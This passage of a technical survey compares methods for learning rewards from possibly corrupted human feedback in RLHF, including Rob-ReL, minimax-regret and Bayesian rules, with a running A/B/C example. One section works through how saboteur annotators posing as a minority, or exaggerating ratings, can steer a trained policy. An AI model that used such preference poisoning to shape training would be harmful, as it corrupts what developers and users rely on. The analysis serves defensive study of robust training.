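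Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, solves this estimation problem for policies that take a sequence of actions. It accepts demonstrations by nearly optimal experts and comparisons of individual runs or whole policies. From recorded runs, it estimates how often each policy takes each action in each situation. It then searches the feasible set for the rewards that maximize and minimize the difference between the two policies. Both searches are convex problems, so the algorithm can solve them efficiently by alternately adjusting the reward and the penalties for violating each constraint. It returns the midpoint of the two differences as its estimate and half the distance between them as the worst-case error.

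The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, the estimate's error is at most the uninformativeness plus a chosen tolerance ε. The reported worst-case error is also accurate to within ε. Some reward must satisfy every constraint with a margin of at least ξ, and the data needed grows in proportion to 1/(ε²ξ²).

Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the method on a small simulated road. After six pieces of feedback, the difference between two driving policies could be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. This range includes zero, so the feedback did not show which policy was better. Rob-ReL estimated the difference at 0.20, with a worst-case error of 0.82; the true difference was 0.39. An arbitrary feasible reward could have given an error of up to 1.64.

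Rob-ReL assumes that every comparison is correct. In the running example, each pair has votes in both directions, so the constraints force A, B and C to have equal scores. No reward satisfies these constraints with a positive margin, so the guarantee does not apply. A developer who suspects corruption has to build the feasible set from bounds on the honest shares instead, and the worst-case loss is then only as trustworthy as the cap on corruption.

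### The price of caution

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that worst-case reward is too cautious. They consider all rewards whose total distance from the learned scores, summed over responses, is at most δ. The policy with the best worst-case reward then maximises

average learned score − δ × probability of the most likely response.

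The penalty is the same whichever response is most likely, so it does not depend on which one the scores rank first. In the running example, the fitted scores are 1.152, 0.576 and 0. With δ = 1, the worst-case-reward policy produces A and B half the time each, while the minimax-regret policy produces A 79% of the time and B 21%.

Wang and colleagues prove that if the learned ranking is correct, the minimax-regret policy is worth at least as much as the half-and-half policy. But if the minority is sincere, B is the best response and the learned ranking is wrong. The half-and-half policy would then be worth 0.80 and the minimax-regret policy 0.74.

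They also trained a small language model against one reward model and scored it with a stronger one. At its peak, the worst-case-reward method improved the score by 0.79, compared with 1.27 for GRPO, a standard training method that doesn't guard against the worst case. Their best minimax-regret method reached 1.43, but a simpler version reached only 1.17, so the advantage over GRPO also depended on other design choices.

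### Which explanations to admit

Worst-case rules depend heavily on which explanations the analyst includes. Suppose the analyst adds the possibility that the 70% are saboteurs and only the 30% are honest. Under that explanation, C is worth 1, B 0.9 and A 0. The one-third mix could now have a regret of 0.4, so always choosing B becomes the minimax-regret policy, with a largest regret of 0.1. Minimax regret ignores probabilities, so the analyst has to change the policy even if they think the new explanation is almost impossible.

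Admitting every possible explanation does not settle which policy to choose. According to *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), if the rewards have no structure, all policies that ever do something absent from the data look equally poor in the worst case. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) notes that the feasible set in inverse reinforcement learning is unbounded. Without an extra limit on the rewards, every policy's worst-case regret is infinite, and it is unclear what bias a particular limit introduces.

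### Attackers who pose as a minority

Protecting a possible minority also gives attackers influence. If the 30% are saboteurs, honest people lose 0.067 per response under the minimax-regret mix, or 0.1 if the developer always produces B.

The loss can be much larger if annotators can exaggerate. Suppose the developer collects ratings with no upper limit, and the saboteurs rate C at 10 and the other responses at 0. If those ratings were sincere, C would be worth 3 on average and A 0.7, so choosing A would lose 2.3. If they are false, choosing C loses 1. Minimax regret produces C with probability 2.3/3.3, or 70%, and honest people lose 0.70 per response. Maximising worst-case reward produces C only 9% of the time. Limiting the rating scale removes most of the influence saboteurs gain by exaggerating, but it prevents sincere people from reporting unusually strong preferences.

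Kleine Buening and colleagues show that annotators can also gain by misreporting under MaxMin-RLHF, a method that maximises the reward of the worst-off annotator or group. A method is strategyproof if no annotator can gain this way. They prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k annotators can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible average value.

One strategyproof method, random dictatorship, picks an annotator at random and follows that person's preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues analyse it for utilities that are linear in known features. In the running example, it would produce A 70% of the time and C 30%. This mix is worth 0.58 if the minority is sincere and 0.70 if it is malicious, while always producing B is worth 0.90 in both cases. Random dictatorship also gives saboteurs 30% of the decisions even if they don't exaggerate.

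### Weighting the explanations

A Bayesian analyst assigns each explanation a probability and chooses the policy with the highest expected value. Let q be the probability that the 30% are malicious. A's expected value is 0.7 + 0.3q and B's is 0.9, so A is better only if q is above 2/3. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) notes that an analyst who maximises expected value generally has no reason to randomise. At q = 2/3, A and B tie, and every mix of them is equally good.

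This approach stops a far-fetched explanation from controlling the decision, but the analyst has to supply q, because the votes can't change it. However many votes there are, an analyst who starts with q = 0.5 will produce B, and one who starts with q = 0.8 will produce A. *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified* (2022) makes the general point that the decision depends on the prior even with unlimited data. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) describes the data as locating the identified region and the prior as determining the beliefs within it.

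Equal weights are not neutral either, because the result depends on how the analyst divides the explanations. With two explanations, equal weights give q = 0.5 and favour B. If the analyst splits sabotage into three kinds (such as bribed annotators, automated accounts and edits to the database), they give q = 0.75 and favour A. Lazzati and Metelli find a similar problem in inverse reinforcement learning. A common prior treats all rewards within fixed limits as equally likely, which makes some policies more likely to be optimal than others before any data arrive. They propose priors that treat the policies evenly, and average over the feasible set because they think worst-case methods may be too conservative.

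An analyst can also combine probabilities with caution. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a pessimistic reward for each response,

−τ ln(expected value of e^(−r/τ)),

where τ is the penalty from policy training. With a large τ this is close to the average reward, and with a small τ it is close to the worst case. At τ = 0.1, A's pessimistic reward exceeds B's only if q is above 91%, compared with 67% for the ordinary average.

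Another option is to use a range of priors. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) discusses robust Bayesian methods that use one prior for what the data can identify and many for what they cannot. If the analyst's range for q is 10% to 50%, B is best throughout the range. If it is 70% to 90%, A is best throughout. The best policy depends on the value of q within the range only if the range includes two thirds. If q could be anything from 0% to 100%, choosing the policy with the highest minimum expected value is the same as maximising worst-case reward.

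A prior also lets the developer calculate the value of learning the cause. At q = 0.5, always producing B has an expected value of 0.90. A developer who learned the cause first could produce B if the minority is sincere and A if it is malicious, which would raise the expected value to 0.95. The gain of 0.05 applies to every response to that prompt, so for a common prompt it could justify paying for the ten trusted annotators described earlier.
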